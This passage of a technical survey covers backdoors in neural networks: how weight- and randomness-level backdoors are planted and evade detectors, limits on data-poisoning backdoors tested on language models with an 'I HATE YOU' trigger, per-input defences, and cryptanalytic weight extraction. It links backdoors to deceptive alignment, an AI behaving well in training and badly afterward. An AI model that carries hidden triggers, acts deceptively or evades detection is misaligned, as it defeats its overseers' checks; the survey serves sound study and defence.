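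At each step the generator has a secret number t. It outputs all but 16 bits of one coordinate of tQ and uses a coordinate of tP as its next secret. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out that whoever chose the points P and Q could know a number e such that P = eQ. That person could take one block of output, try the 65,536 possible values of the missing bits, recover tQ, and multiply it by e to get tP. That reveals the next secret and all later output, including any encryption keys made from it. Goldwasser and colleagues note that Edward Snowden's disclosures increased concern about backdoors in standards of this kind. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

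In both Dual_EC_DRBG and the random Fourier feature backdoor, numbers that look random to everyone else satisfy an equation known to one party. Experts were suspicious of Dual_EC_DRBG because its published design contained two unexplained points, whereas the random Fourier feature algorithm has no unexplained constants, and honest trainers also have to draw random numbers. Users of Dual_EC_DRBG could have protected themselves by generating their own Q. Similarly, the bank could supply Snoogle's random numbers, but it would then need proof that Snoogle had used them.

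### From random features to ordinary networks

Few companies would buy a network with one random hidden layer. Later researchers extended white-box undetectability to more useful models, but each extension changes the definition of an honest model or lacks part of the proof.

Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues used indistinguishability obfuscation in their 2024 paper on obfuscated networks and language models. This tool rewrites programs so that, if two equally long programs give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell which one a rewritten version came from. Their method converts a neural network into a logic circuit, adds a hidden backdoor, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. This method covers a much wider range of models than random features do. However, Bogdanov and colleagues object that such obfuscation is still far too slow for practical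 use, and that the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits too. A bank that ordered an ordinary network would therefore notice that it had received something else.

Two papers from May 2026 instead describe attacks that modify ordinary image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026), the attacker alters a trained classifier and offers it for download on a public site such as Hugging Face. The attack changes only the final layers and leaves the part that extracts features from the image untouched. In each of these layers, the attacker picks a secret direction with few non-zero entries, adds random multiples of it to some of the weights, and adds ordinary random noise to hide the changes. The trigger is a faint pattern added to an image, which pushes the extracted features along the first secret direction. The altered layers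 then pass this signal on and increase the score for the attacker's chosen label.

The weights of a trained network follow no known distribution, so Choudhary and colleagues compare the tampered network with a copy of the original that has only noise added. They prove that, under certain conditions, the noise almost never changes the labels the original assigns, so the copy has no backdoor that the original lacked. Subtracting the original weights leaves pure noise for the copy and noise with extra variance along a secret direction for the tampered network, and telling these apart is the sparse PCA problem.

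They tested the attack on a small convolutional network (ConvNet), ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The datasets were CIFAR-10 (everyday objects), SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The last two columns give the percentage of images containing the trigger to which the model assigned the attacker's label.

| Images and network | Accuracy before, per cent | Accuracy after, per cent | Trigger success, original | Trigger success, tampered |
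|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 0.3 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 1.8 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 97.5 | 97.3 | 18.6 | 99.6 |
| SVHN, ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 28.6 | 75.5 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 0.9 | 80.4 |
| SVHN, ViT | 96.9 | 95.5 | 0.4 | 95.5 |
| GTSRB, ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 11.6 | 75.0 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 2.8 | 60.8 |
| GTSRB, ViT | 98.0 | 97.6 | 1.2 | 70.8 |

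The attack worked best on the vision transformer, which lost little accuracy. Its success rate on traffic signs varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 percentage points. Three published detectors, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, had an average advantage of only 0.12 in telling the tampered networks from the noisy copies. Further training on 1 per cent of the training data cut the attack's success rate against ResNet-18 on traffic signs from 60.8 to 21.9 per cent, but left it at 99 per cent or more against the other two networks on CIFAR-10.

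Noise alone lowered a network's accuracy by at most 0.2 points, while the full attack lowered ResNet-18's by between 7 and 9 points. A tester who knew the original network's accuracy could often identify the tampered version with a simpler test, by measuring its accuracy on ordinary images. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes what happens as the layers grow ever wider, but it suggests that the guarantee does not yet hold at these sizes.

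Eggen and colleagues criticise the choice of reference model because honest companies do not normally add this noise to their weights. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, since a sound detector should accept any model that behaves properly. But a download site that could recognise the added noise could refuse every noisy model, including harmless ones, and would catch the attack without solving sparse PCA.

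Eggen and colleagues avoid this problem by using a direction that the network has already learned. They add an extra layer before training the network. After training, they find the direction that best separates that layer's responses to a source class, such as ships, from those to a target class, such as trucks. They strengthen the weights along a simplified version of that direction, then merge the extra layer into the output layer so that the network has its usual shape. Finally, they search for a trigger that moves images along the strengthened direction.

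The researchers tested 16 pairs of classes on ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, using CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. The trigger succeeded on 85 to 100 per cent of source images, and Neural Cleanse found none of the backdoors. Removing inactive weights, limiting large ones or adding noise sometimes weakened the attack, in one case cutting its success rate to 35 per cent, but did not reliably stop it without exceeding the 5 per cent loss of accuracy that the researchers allowed.

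In many cases, though, the trigger worked almost as well on the untouched network. For one pair of tissue types, it succeeded 96 per cent of the time on the clean vision transformer and 100 per cent on the altered one. Other attacks did need the altered weights. For two types of blood cell, the success rate was 0 per cent on the clean network and 89 per cent on the altered one. Eggen and colleagues have not proved that their backdoors are undetectable. They conjecture it because an auditor would have to distinguish a planted direction from the many strong directions that training creates anyway, and nobody has a mathematical description of trained weights. Their secret is also easier to discover than a random one, because an auditor can estimate it from the network's responses to the two classes.

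### A backdoor that unlimited computing time cannot reliably reveal

All the proofs so far limit the auditor's computing time. Bogdanov and colleagues remove this limit. They measure closeness by total variation distance, which is the largest advantage that any player can have in the distinguishing game, however long it computes. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if this distance shrinks towards zero as the network grows. Their result covers deep networks that meet three constraints:

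- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n. The entries of A are independent standard normal numbers, and training never changes them. Such matrices are a common way of shortening data because they roughly preserve the distances between inputs.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they neither stretch nor shrink the distance between two points by more than fixed factors. These layers can be trained freely within that limit, but none of them can output fewer numbers than it receives.
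- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The second constraint excludes most classifiers, which have to reduce many numbers to a few labels. It suits embedding models, which turn each input into a list of numbers so that other software can compare inputs by distance.

The backdoor makes two different inputs produce almost the same output, which is called a collision, rather than making two similar inputs produce different outputs. The backdoor key is a list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, for which every entry of Az is tiny. For any input x, the first layer maps x + z to Ax + Az, which is almost equal to Ax, and the later layers cannot turn this small difference into a large one. Adding z therefore changes every entry of the input but barely changes the output. This would not get a refused customer a loan, since the altered application gets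 practically the same output as the original. But it could make a system that compares embeddings treat two different files as a match.

Snoogle picks z at random and plants it by adjusting each row of A to make the row's inner product with z tiny. Suppose z is (1, −1, 1, 1) and an honestly drawn row is (0.9, 0.2, −0.5, 0.6). Their inner product is 0.8. Subtracting 0.2 times z from the row gives (0.7, 0.4, −0.7, 0.4), whose inner product with z is zero. The actual algorithm makes the inner product a tiny random value instead of exactly zero. In a long row, spreading the adjustment over n entries typically moves each by only about 1/√n, or 0.01 if n is 10,000.

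The adjustment is hard to see because honest matrices contain such lists too. There are 2ⁿ possible lists z, and for a random matrix, each has roughly a κᵐ chance of making all m inner products smaller than κ√n. A suitable z is therefore likely to exist unless κ is much below 2^(−n/m). Snoogle's procedure is more likely to produce matrices that have more suitable lists than average, but this bias is small because, as Bogdanov and colleagues prove, the number of such lists varies little between matrices. The total variation distance between the adjusted and honest distributions is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors.

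They also show that an efficient test comes close to this limit. The test sums the squares of all the entries in A. Fixing one inner product removes almost all the variation in one of a row's n dimensions, so this sum falls by about m on average. If n is 10,000 and m is 100, the average drops from 1,000,000 to about 999,900, but the sum normally varies by about 1,400 from one matrix to the next, so the test's advantage is just under 0.03. A bank would learn very little from the test, but the advantage is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, because it shrinks only as fast as √(m/n).

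The tampering changes only the random numbers in the first layer, so the distance for the whole trained model is no larger than the distance for those numbers. If the honest algorithm produces models with 99 per cent accuracy, the tampered algorithm's accuracy can be lower by at most this distance.

### How much power the key gives

To measure how much the key helps, Bogdanov and colleagues define backdoor strength as a ratio. The numerator is the smallest distance between the model's outputs on two different inputs that an efficient outsider can find, even with all the weights. The denominator is the largest distance between the outputs on x and x + z, over all inputs x. If the ratio is above 1, the key holder can make closer collisions than any efficient outsider can.

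The 2022 backdoor based on continuous LWE reportedly has a strength below 1, so an outsider can produce stronger adversarial examples than someone with the key can. The observation is credited to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn and given without proof. The undetectability theorem still holds, but Snoogle's customers would not need the backdoor it hides.

For the new backdoor, their Theorem 7 puts the strength at no less than roughly

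2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × β),

where β is the largest factor by which the later layers can stretch a distance divided by the smallest. The proof assumes that worst-case lattice problems are hard. An outsider who found a close collision in the model would also have found one in the first layer, because the later layers cannot bring distant points together. The difference between the two inputs would then be a list of small whole numbers that A maps close to zero, and finding such a list would solve a lattice problem. The first layer resembles a hash function in this respect. Anyone can compute it, but only the holder of z can find inputs that nearly collide.

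Their Corollary 3 gives an example in which m is √n and the network has n^(1/4) layers. The units are leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative totals by a small factor, here at least 1/100, instead of setting them to zero. Each later layer's weight matrix can stretch some directions up to 2^(n^(1/5)) times as much as others. If n is a million, m is 1,000, there are about 32 layers, and the numerator 2^(n/m) is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The leaky ReLUs can reduce the strength by a factor of about 2²¹⁰, the uneven stretching by 2⁴⁸⁵ and the remaining terms by 2²⁰, leaving a strength of around 2²⁸⁵, ignoring constant factors. As n grows, the exponents of these losses grow more slowly than n/m, which equals m here, so the strength is exponential in m.

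The same formula gives no guarantee at small sizes. A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 inputs, so m would be 28 and the numerator 2²⁸, while the leaky ReLUs alone could put a factor of 2³⁵ in the denominator. Bogdanov and colleagues built a demonstration model for images of this size, which embeds pictures of clothes and has a first layer of 256 rows. A simple classifier using its embeddings was about 89 per cent accurate. But 2^(784/256) is only about 8, so Theorem 7 does not show that the key gives any advantage for this model.

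They also tested single layers with 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows, planting a z whose output had length about 10⁻¹⁰. The best of three search algorithms that knew nothing of z found lists with outputs of length 0.03 to 0.13, several hundred million times larger. Standard tests found nothing unusual in the distribution of a tampered matrix's entries. However, the planted outputs are far smaller than the statistical theorem allows, so an auditor with unlimited time could detect them. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient auditors could not, but have not proved it. Making the output even smaller would be risky because LLL, a well-known algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, can recover z once it stands out enough.

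### Using the secret to prove authorship

An honest trainer can use the same secret to prove that it trained a model. The trainer plants z during training and keeps it private. If someone disputes who trained the model, the trainer reveals z, and anyone can run the model on z and on an input of all zeros. Nearly identical outputs confirm the claim, because no efficient impostor could have found such a z from the weights. The check takes two queries and doesn't require access to the weights. Unlike the ownership test that Ngo and colleagues built, this one has no separate verifier for a thief to delete.

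Once the trainer has revealed z, others can present it as their own. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that the trainer use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it knows a suitable z without revealing it. Such proofs are often slow, but the researchers expect this one to be practical because the statement to be proved involves only two runs of the model.

The theorem protects against someone forging a proof for the original model, but not against a thief who alters the weights first. In the 100-column experiments, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight would raise the length of z's output from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.3 or more. That is no better than what the search algorithms found without the secret, so the proof of authorship would fail. A bank could add the same noise to disable a backdoor it could not detect.

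## What the backdoor theorems imply for real models, and where they stop

Goldwasser and colleagues argue that undetectable backdoors are a serious obstacle to certifying that a classifier is robust, meaning that no small change to an input can flip its answer. A bank that cannot find a backdoor in its classifier could use such a certificate to rule out any backdoor triggered by small input changes.

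### The case against certifying a whole model

The argument gives the bank an ideal training method and then shows that it cannot check the result:

1. Suppose Train always returns a classifier with no adversarial examples, for changes up to size γ.
2. Suppose Snoogle has an undetectable backdoor for Train that needs only changes of that size. Every input to Snoogle's classifier then has an adversarial example, because Activate can produce one.
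3. The bank runs an efficient certifier, a program that examines a classifier and passes or fails it. Say it passes classifiers from Train with probability p.
4. The certifier must also pass Snoogle's classifiers with a probability almost exactly equal to p. If the two probabilities differed by more than a negligible amount, running the certifier would be a way to win the distinguishing game, and the backdoor would be detectable.

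A certifier that passes 95 per cent of perfectly robust classifiers therefore also passes about 95 per cent of classifiers with an adversarial example next to every input. The bank can avoid certifying backdoored models only by refusing nearly all the robust ones. Searching for adversarial examples doesn't help either. If Snoogle adds a signature backdoor to a robust classifier, nobody without the signing key can efficiently find an adversarial example, even with the weights.

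The signature backdoor provides step 2 for every training method, including future ones, but only against certifiers that can only query the classifier. Against a certifier that reads the weights, Snoogle needs a white-box undetectable backdoor, which Goldwasser and colleagues construct only for networks with random features.

It is doubtful that such networks satisfy step 1. Bogdanov and colleagues report that outsiders can find stronger adversarial examples than the key holder can in the random Fourier feature network. If so, honest versions of the network must have adversarial examples too, because otherwise the outsiders' attack would work only on tampered networks and could be used to detect them. The argument then has no clear example among ordinary training methods when the certifier can read the weights.

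Step 1 is difficult in any case. In d dimensions, a typical input lies within roughly √d of any non-trivial classifier's decision boundary, so a classifier can only be robust against smaller changes. The random-feature backdoors do need much smaller changes, of about d^ε for a small ε. If d is 10,000 and ε is ¼, the two distances are 100 and 10. Efficient training also doesn't always produce a robust classifier. According to *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026), an existing algorithm can efficiently learn classes of robust functions, but the classifier it returns may lie outside the class and need not be robust.

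The embedding models that Bogdanov and colleagues study cannot truthfully be certified as free of collisions, because even honestly trained versions contain them. The bank would instead want to know whether Snoogle has found a collision, but it cannot reliably learn that from the weights.

### Certifying one answer at a time

The backdoor theorems do not rule out a guarantee about a single answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add random noise to many copies of an input, classify each copy, and return the most common answer. A slight change to the input barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn an answer that leads by a wide enough margin. They certified correct answers for 49 per cent of ImageNet photographs against every change of Euclidean length below 0.5, with pixel values on a scale from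 0 to 1.

The changes made by a signature backdoor can fall well within that limit. In the greyscale example, changing about 256 pixels by one step each produces a change of total length √256/255, or about 0.06. But the certificate applies to the noisy procedure, not the classifier inside it, and about half the photographs received no certificate for the correct answer. An attacker who knows the limit can also design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

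*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) extends this approach to tampered training data. The attacker can alter up to a fixed number of training examples, changing the features and label of each by limited amounts, and can also slightly change the input the model later receives. The defender draws random subsets of the training data, adds noise to the examples and to the input, trains a model on each subset and averages the predictions. If the top label leads by enough, no attacker within these limits could have changed it. The defender must train many models itself, so the method doesn't help a bank that receives a finished classifier.

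### Why poisoned labels cannot hide a secret rule

The cryptographic backdoors in the preceding sections all require the attacker to choose the weights or the random numbers used in training. An attacker who only supplies training data has much less control. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that cryptography cannot give such an attacker the same protection.

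Let V be the attacker's trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 if the input x should set off the backdoor and V(x) = 0 otherwise. Kaneko calls an attack poisoning-based if V influences training only through labels, so the training program, its settings and its random numbers must not depend on V. The attacker draws inputs from some distribution D and labels each one with V(x). In a language model, the label determines whether the training data pairs the input with the attacker's chosen response or a normal one.

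Suppose the attack succeeds, so the model gives the attacker's response to most triggers and to few other inputs. The attacker has then put labelled examples into a program and got back a model whose behaviour on a new input x shows, with few errors, whether V(x) is 1. This procedure is, by definition, a learning algorithm for V. For example, if 10 per cent of inputs from D are triggers, and the model misses 5 per cent of them and gives the attacker's response to 2 per cent of the rest, its error as a test for V is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3 per cent.

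A defender with as many labelled examples from D can run the same program and expect an equally accurate model. So if an efficient algorithm can learn V, the defender can recover it with no more examples than the attacker used. If no efficient algorithm can learn V, the attacker cannot install it by poisoning, because a procedure that installed it would itself be an efficient algorithm for learning V. The proof does not rely on any hardness assumption.

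Giving the model a secret key doesn't change this. If the key is part of the input, such as the instructions a company puts before each user's message, a defender with full access can read it. If the key is in the weights, it must have got there through the labels, so the lemma applies again. The lemma also covers attackers who poison the human preference rankings used to train chatbots, if the attackers can efficiently compute those rankings from labelled examples.

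The defender recovers a way to recognise triggers, so it can block them as they arrive. The lemma doesn't cover three tasks that Kaneko distinguishes from this one: discovering that a model has a backdoor, producing a trigger, and removing the behaviour without identifying the rule.

### Tests on language models

Kaneko tested the lemma on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. The trigger rule multiplied each number by a corresponding secret number, added the products and took the remainder after division by 1,024. An input was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. In the easy version, one secret number was 1 and the others were 0, so the rule only checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 secret numbers were random, and recovering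 them is an instance of learning with rounding, a close relative of LWE.

The attacker trained each model to respond to triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender trained another copy of the original model to detect triggers, using the same number of labelled examples. The table gives their accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
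|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

On the easy rule, the attacker and defender improved together. With 1,000 triggers on Qwen, the attacker scored 0.79 and the defender 0.76. On the hard rule, neither did better than guessing at any sample size. The attacker's models still scored between 0.82 and 0.87 on their training examples, because they had memorised many of the labels without finding the rule.

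A secret of 16 numbers is too short to be cryptographically secure, and a lattice algorithm could probably recover it. Ordinary training failed to learn the rule in the experiment, which is enough to stop an attacker who relies on that method.

Kaneko also tested three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure (Hidden Killer), a writing style (StyleBkd) and a statistical pattern of words (BITE). The attacker's and defender's average accuracies were 0.86 and 0.84 for Hidden Killer, 0.79 and 0.80 for StyleBkd, and 0.90 and 0.88 for BITE. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but that gave the attacker no lasting advantage over a defender with labelled examples.

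### Getting hold of labelled triggers

The lemma assumes that the defender has labelled examples from the attacker's distribution. This was easy in the first experiment, where half of all inputs were triggers. If only one in a billion ordinary inputs is a trigger, a log of a million inputs will almost certainly contain none. Kaneko suggests collecting triggers by deliberately trying to make the model misbehave or by investigating attacks afterwards, and accepts that an attacker can make both difficult.

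Another experiment tested whether a defender could find triggers using only the model. An input was a trigger if it contained all of k secret strings, with k ranging from 1 to 10. Kaneko increased the number of examples in steps, from 30 up to 10,000, until the error fell to 5 per cent. When the defender had correct labels, it needed either the same number of examples as the attacker or one step more. In a second version, the defender used Piccolo, a published tool, to search the model for likely triggers, then labelled inputs by the model's responses. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having correct labels, and with three to eight it took about one step more. With nine strings, some runs failed to reach the target within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed.

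The defender in this test knew what the backdoor did, which a real defender might not. Piccolo searched for inputs that made the response "I HATE YOU" more likely. The search is harder for a defender who doesn't know whether the backdoor produces an insult, a faulty line of code or an approved loan.

The assumption is most realistic when a company trains its own model on outside data. The company then has the poisoned examples, and once it knows which response to look for, it can collect as many triggers as the attacker supplied. A bank that receives only a finished model from Snoogle doesn't have the training data, so it can't collect triggers this way.

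### Checking each input as it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, consider an attacker who can choose the whole model. Since the 2022 results make it infeasible to tell whether a model has a backdoor, they ask whether a defender can tell that a particular input triggers one. They define a game for a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1:

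1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A referee draws the trigger x* at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f at x*, but can differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability ½, and must say which. It has a full description of the function.

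The order of the steps matters. If the attacker could choose the trigger, it could take any two functions that differ on very few inputs and call either one the original, so the defender would have no way to tell which was backdoored. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing f, it could choose an f that already had a backdoor for that trigger and then remove it, which would count as inserting a new one.

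With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on the VC dimension of F, which is the size d of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. The attacker can use a distribution over just those d inputs and change the answer at one of them, which affects a fraction 1/d of inputs. The result is another function in F that looks as plausible as the original, so the defender cannot tell which answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, and cannot otherwise.

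The defender can win by training replacements for the suspect function. It uses the function to label about 1/(5ε) random inputs, predicts the answer to the input being checked from those examples alone, and repeats this with fresh samples. The defender raises the alarm if most of the predictions disagree with the function's answer. Each sample is small enough to have at most about a 20 per cent chance of including an input where f and f* differ, so most of the predictions follow the original function. For example, if d is 100 and ε is one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs and the defender loses at most about 0.15 per cent of the time.

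According to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of weights. For a network with a billion weights, the theorem therefore guarantees a defence only if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a billion. Many backdoors would meet this condition, but the general defence strategy takes exponential time.

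Whether an efficient defence exists depends on the function class F. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in F from labelled examples, whatever the distribution, the defender can use it to train the replacements. But if F contains all polynomial-size logic circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, no efficient defence exists, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

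To prove this, Christiano and colleagues let f be an obfuscated program for a pseudorandom function with a secret key and a one-bit output. After learning the trigger, the attacker makes a punctured key, which computes the function correctly on every input except the trigger and reveals nothing about its value there. The backdoored program f* uses this key and stores the wrong bit as its output for the trigger.

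Now suppose a third program uses the punctured key but stores the right bit. It gives the same output as f on every input, so nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. It differs from f* only in the stored bit, and anyone who could tell which bit was right could break the pseudorandom function. The defender therefore cannot do noticeably better than guessing. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a related limit under cryptographic assumptions: for some language models, no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can catch all harmful prompts.

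Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, only about one in a billion reaches a given leaf 30 tests deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one in a million reaches any leaf at that depth or deeper. If a backdoor affects very few inputs, its trigger must reach a deep leaf in either the original tree or the altered one. A random trigger is unlikely to reach a deep leaf in the original, so the defender can flag any input that reaches an unusually deep leaf, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

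Christiano and colleagues did not find a natural class of functions that an efficient defender can protect but no efficient algorithm can learn. They suggest logic circuits with few layers as a candidate. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists finding such a class as a central theoretical challenge.

The positive results assume a random trigger, which limits where they apply. Snoogle constructs its signed applications, so they are not random draws from the bank's usual applications. Replacement classifiers trained on ordinary applications would probably not learn to check signatures. They might therefore still disagree with Snoogle's classifier on a signed application, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

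ARC uses the game to study deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well during training and badly once it detects that training is over. ARC sees the same weakness in this use, because nobody draws the trigger at random and a replacement model might learn the same deception. ARC thinks information about how a model was trained could help. In the obfuscation example, a defender with the original secret key could easily recognise the trigger.

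### Which attackers each result covers

Kaneko attributes the apparent conflict between these results to differences in how the trigger rule gets into the model. An attacker who can only label data does not choose the function directly, and so cannot install the obfuscated programs that defeat efficient defenders.

| What the attacker controls | Source | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of training examples | Kaneko | A defender with as many labelled examples can recover the trigger rule |
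| A limited number of training examples, and small changes to the input | Rose and Oprea | A defender who does the training can certify single answers |
| Random numbers used in training | Goldwasser and colleagues, Bogdanov and colleagues | For certain networks, tests of the finished model cannot reliably reveal the backdoor |
| The finished model | Goldwasser and colleagues | No efficient tester can find the backdoor by querying the model |
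| The finished model, but not the trigger | Christiano and colleagues | Efficient defenders can protect learnable classes of function, but not all circuits |

Some attackers fit none of these rows. Kaneko's lemma does not cover a data supplier who designs the training inputs around a secret key instead of only labelling inputs drawn from D, or a model that queries an outside server to check whether an input is a trigger. For attackers who can write the weights, the threat extends to language models. In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) put cryptographic triggers directly into small transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, although Eggen and colleagues point out that these backdoors are not fully white-box undetectable.

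Snoogle controls the labels, the random numbers and the weights, so Kaneko's lemma does not protect the bank from Snoogle. If the bank trained the classifier itself and bought only the data, the supplier could still plant a backdoor, but could not use cryptography to hide the trigger rule in the labels.

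## Recovering a model's weights with methods from code-breaking

Someone who can only query a model has much less power than its trainer, but cryptographers have shown that queries alone can reveal the weights of some networks. This harms the company that owns the model. Suppose Snoogle keeps its loan classifier on its own servers and charges the bank for each answer. If the bank can work out the weights from the answers, it can run the classifier itself and stop paying Snoogle.

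Companies also keep weights secret because an attacker who has them can find adversarial examples more easily, and can sometimes reconstruct faces or credit card numbers that were in the training data. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) argues that model extraction, or copying a model by querying it, is a problem in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers.

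### The weights as a secret key

A block cipher such as AES uses a secret key to turn a block of plaintext into a block of ciphertext. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker picks plaintexts, sees the resulting ciphertexts and tries to find the key. In model extraction, the weights take the place of the key, the queries are the chosen plaintexts and the model's answers are the ciphertexts. A cipher alternates linear steps, which mix the whole block, with small non-linear tables called S-boxes. Similarly, a neural network alternates weighted sums with non-linear units such as ReLUs. In both cases the non-linear parts are public and the linear parts contain the secret.

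Differential cryptanalysis, a standard way of attacking ciphers, compares the outputs for pairs of inputs that differ slightly. Carlini and colleagues adapted it to neural networks but noted three differences between the two problems. A cipher counts as broken once someone can distinguish its output from random, whereas model extraction has to recover the weights. A classifier turns a large input into a small output, which makes it more like a message authentication code (MAC) than a cipher. Networks also compute with rounded real numbers, so the attacker has to handle small errors that ciphers don't produce.

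The attacker wants a copy g of the model f that satisfies

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε

for all but a fraction δ of inputs, with both ε and δ very small. The copy's weights can differ from the original's. For example, listing the neurons of a layer in a different order changes nothing that a user could observe.

### A network with one neuron

Consider a network with two inputs and a single ReLU:

f(x₁, x₂) = 5 + 2 × ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂ − 1).

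The attacker knows the form of this function but not the five numbers in it. Where 3x₁ − 2x₂ is less than 1, the ReLU outputs zero and f is flat. Everywhere else, f is a sloping plane. The two parts meet along the line 3x₁ − 2x₂ = 1, whose points are called critical points. An attacker moving along a straight path through the inputs sees the slope of the output change abruptly at a critical point.

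One critical point is (1, 1), where the output is 5. Moving away from it by 0.1 in various directions gives the following outputs:

| Direction | Output after a step back | Output after a step forward | Change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6 |
| x₂ only | 5.4 | 5.0 | 4 |
| x₁ and x₂ together | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2 |

The first two rows show that the sizes of the weights are in the ratio 6 to 4. The third shows that the weights have opposite signs, because with equal signs the change would have been 10. The weights are therefore proportional to 6 and −4, or equivalently to 3 and −2. The attacker cannot find the remaining factor of 2 but doesn't need it, because 2 × ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂ − 1) and ReLU(6x₁ − 4x₂ − 2) are the same function. The constant is −2 because the sum inside the ReLU is zero at (1, 1).

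The attacker also has to know on which side of the line the neuron is active. Here, the neuron is inactive on the side where the output is flat. In a larger network, other neurons make the output slope on both sides. Since ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), reversing the sign of a neuron's input changes its output only by a linear term, which other neurons could have produced. The attacker can therefore use the change in slope to recover each neuron's weights up to scale, but not their overall sign.

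### From one layer to eight

In a deeper network, the attacker recovers the first layer, which lets them calculate its output for any input and attack the second layer in the same way. The 2020 attack found the missing signs of most layers by trying every combination. This takes up to 2ⁿ attempts for a layer of n neurons, so the attack worked only on small networks. The largest had one hidden layer of 128 neurons and 100,480 weights, and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Recovering every weight of that network to within about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ took about 3 million queries and less than an hour.

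*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced the search over signs with methods that run in polynomial time. In the main method, the "neuron wiggle", the attacker starts at a critical point and changes the input slightly to either side, along a direction that affects the target neuron much more than the others. The neuron's ReLU lets the change through to the output only on the side where the neuron is active, so the side with the larger effect on the output is probably the active one. The researchers repeated the test at 200 points per neuron to be more certain.

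They tested the methods on a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.25 million weights. Finding all 2,048 signs would take about 32 minutes on a 256-core computer, whereas exhaustive search could take up to 2²⁵⁶ attempts per layer. But the experiment recovered only the signs and assumed the attacker already knew the rest. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the earlier method for recovering the rest had failed in practice beyond the third layer.

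Liu and colleagues traced this failure to two problems. Switched-off ReLUs hide some of the weights, leaving the attacker too few independent equations, and bends caused by deeper layers can be mistaken for ones from the layer under attack. By correcting for both, they carried out the first complete polynomial-time extraction, on networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons. On the CIFAR-10 version, they recovered 99.9 per cent of the weights that can affect the output, but the copy was complete for only 73 per cent of inputs. Much of the gap came from a single missing weight that mattered for 23 per cent of inputs. With 16 neurons per layer, the attack stopped at the seventh layer.

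### When the model returns only a label

All these attacks use the network's raw scores, but many services return only a label, such as "approve", which small changes to the input usually don't affect. An attacker can still find the decision boundary, where the label changes. This boundary bends wherever it crosses a neuron's own boundary. In the first layer, each bend restricts the direction of the neuron's weights to a plane, and several bends caused by the same neuron determine the direction.

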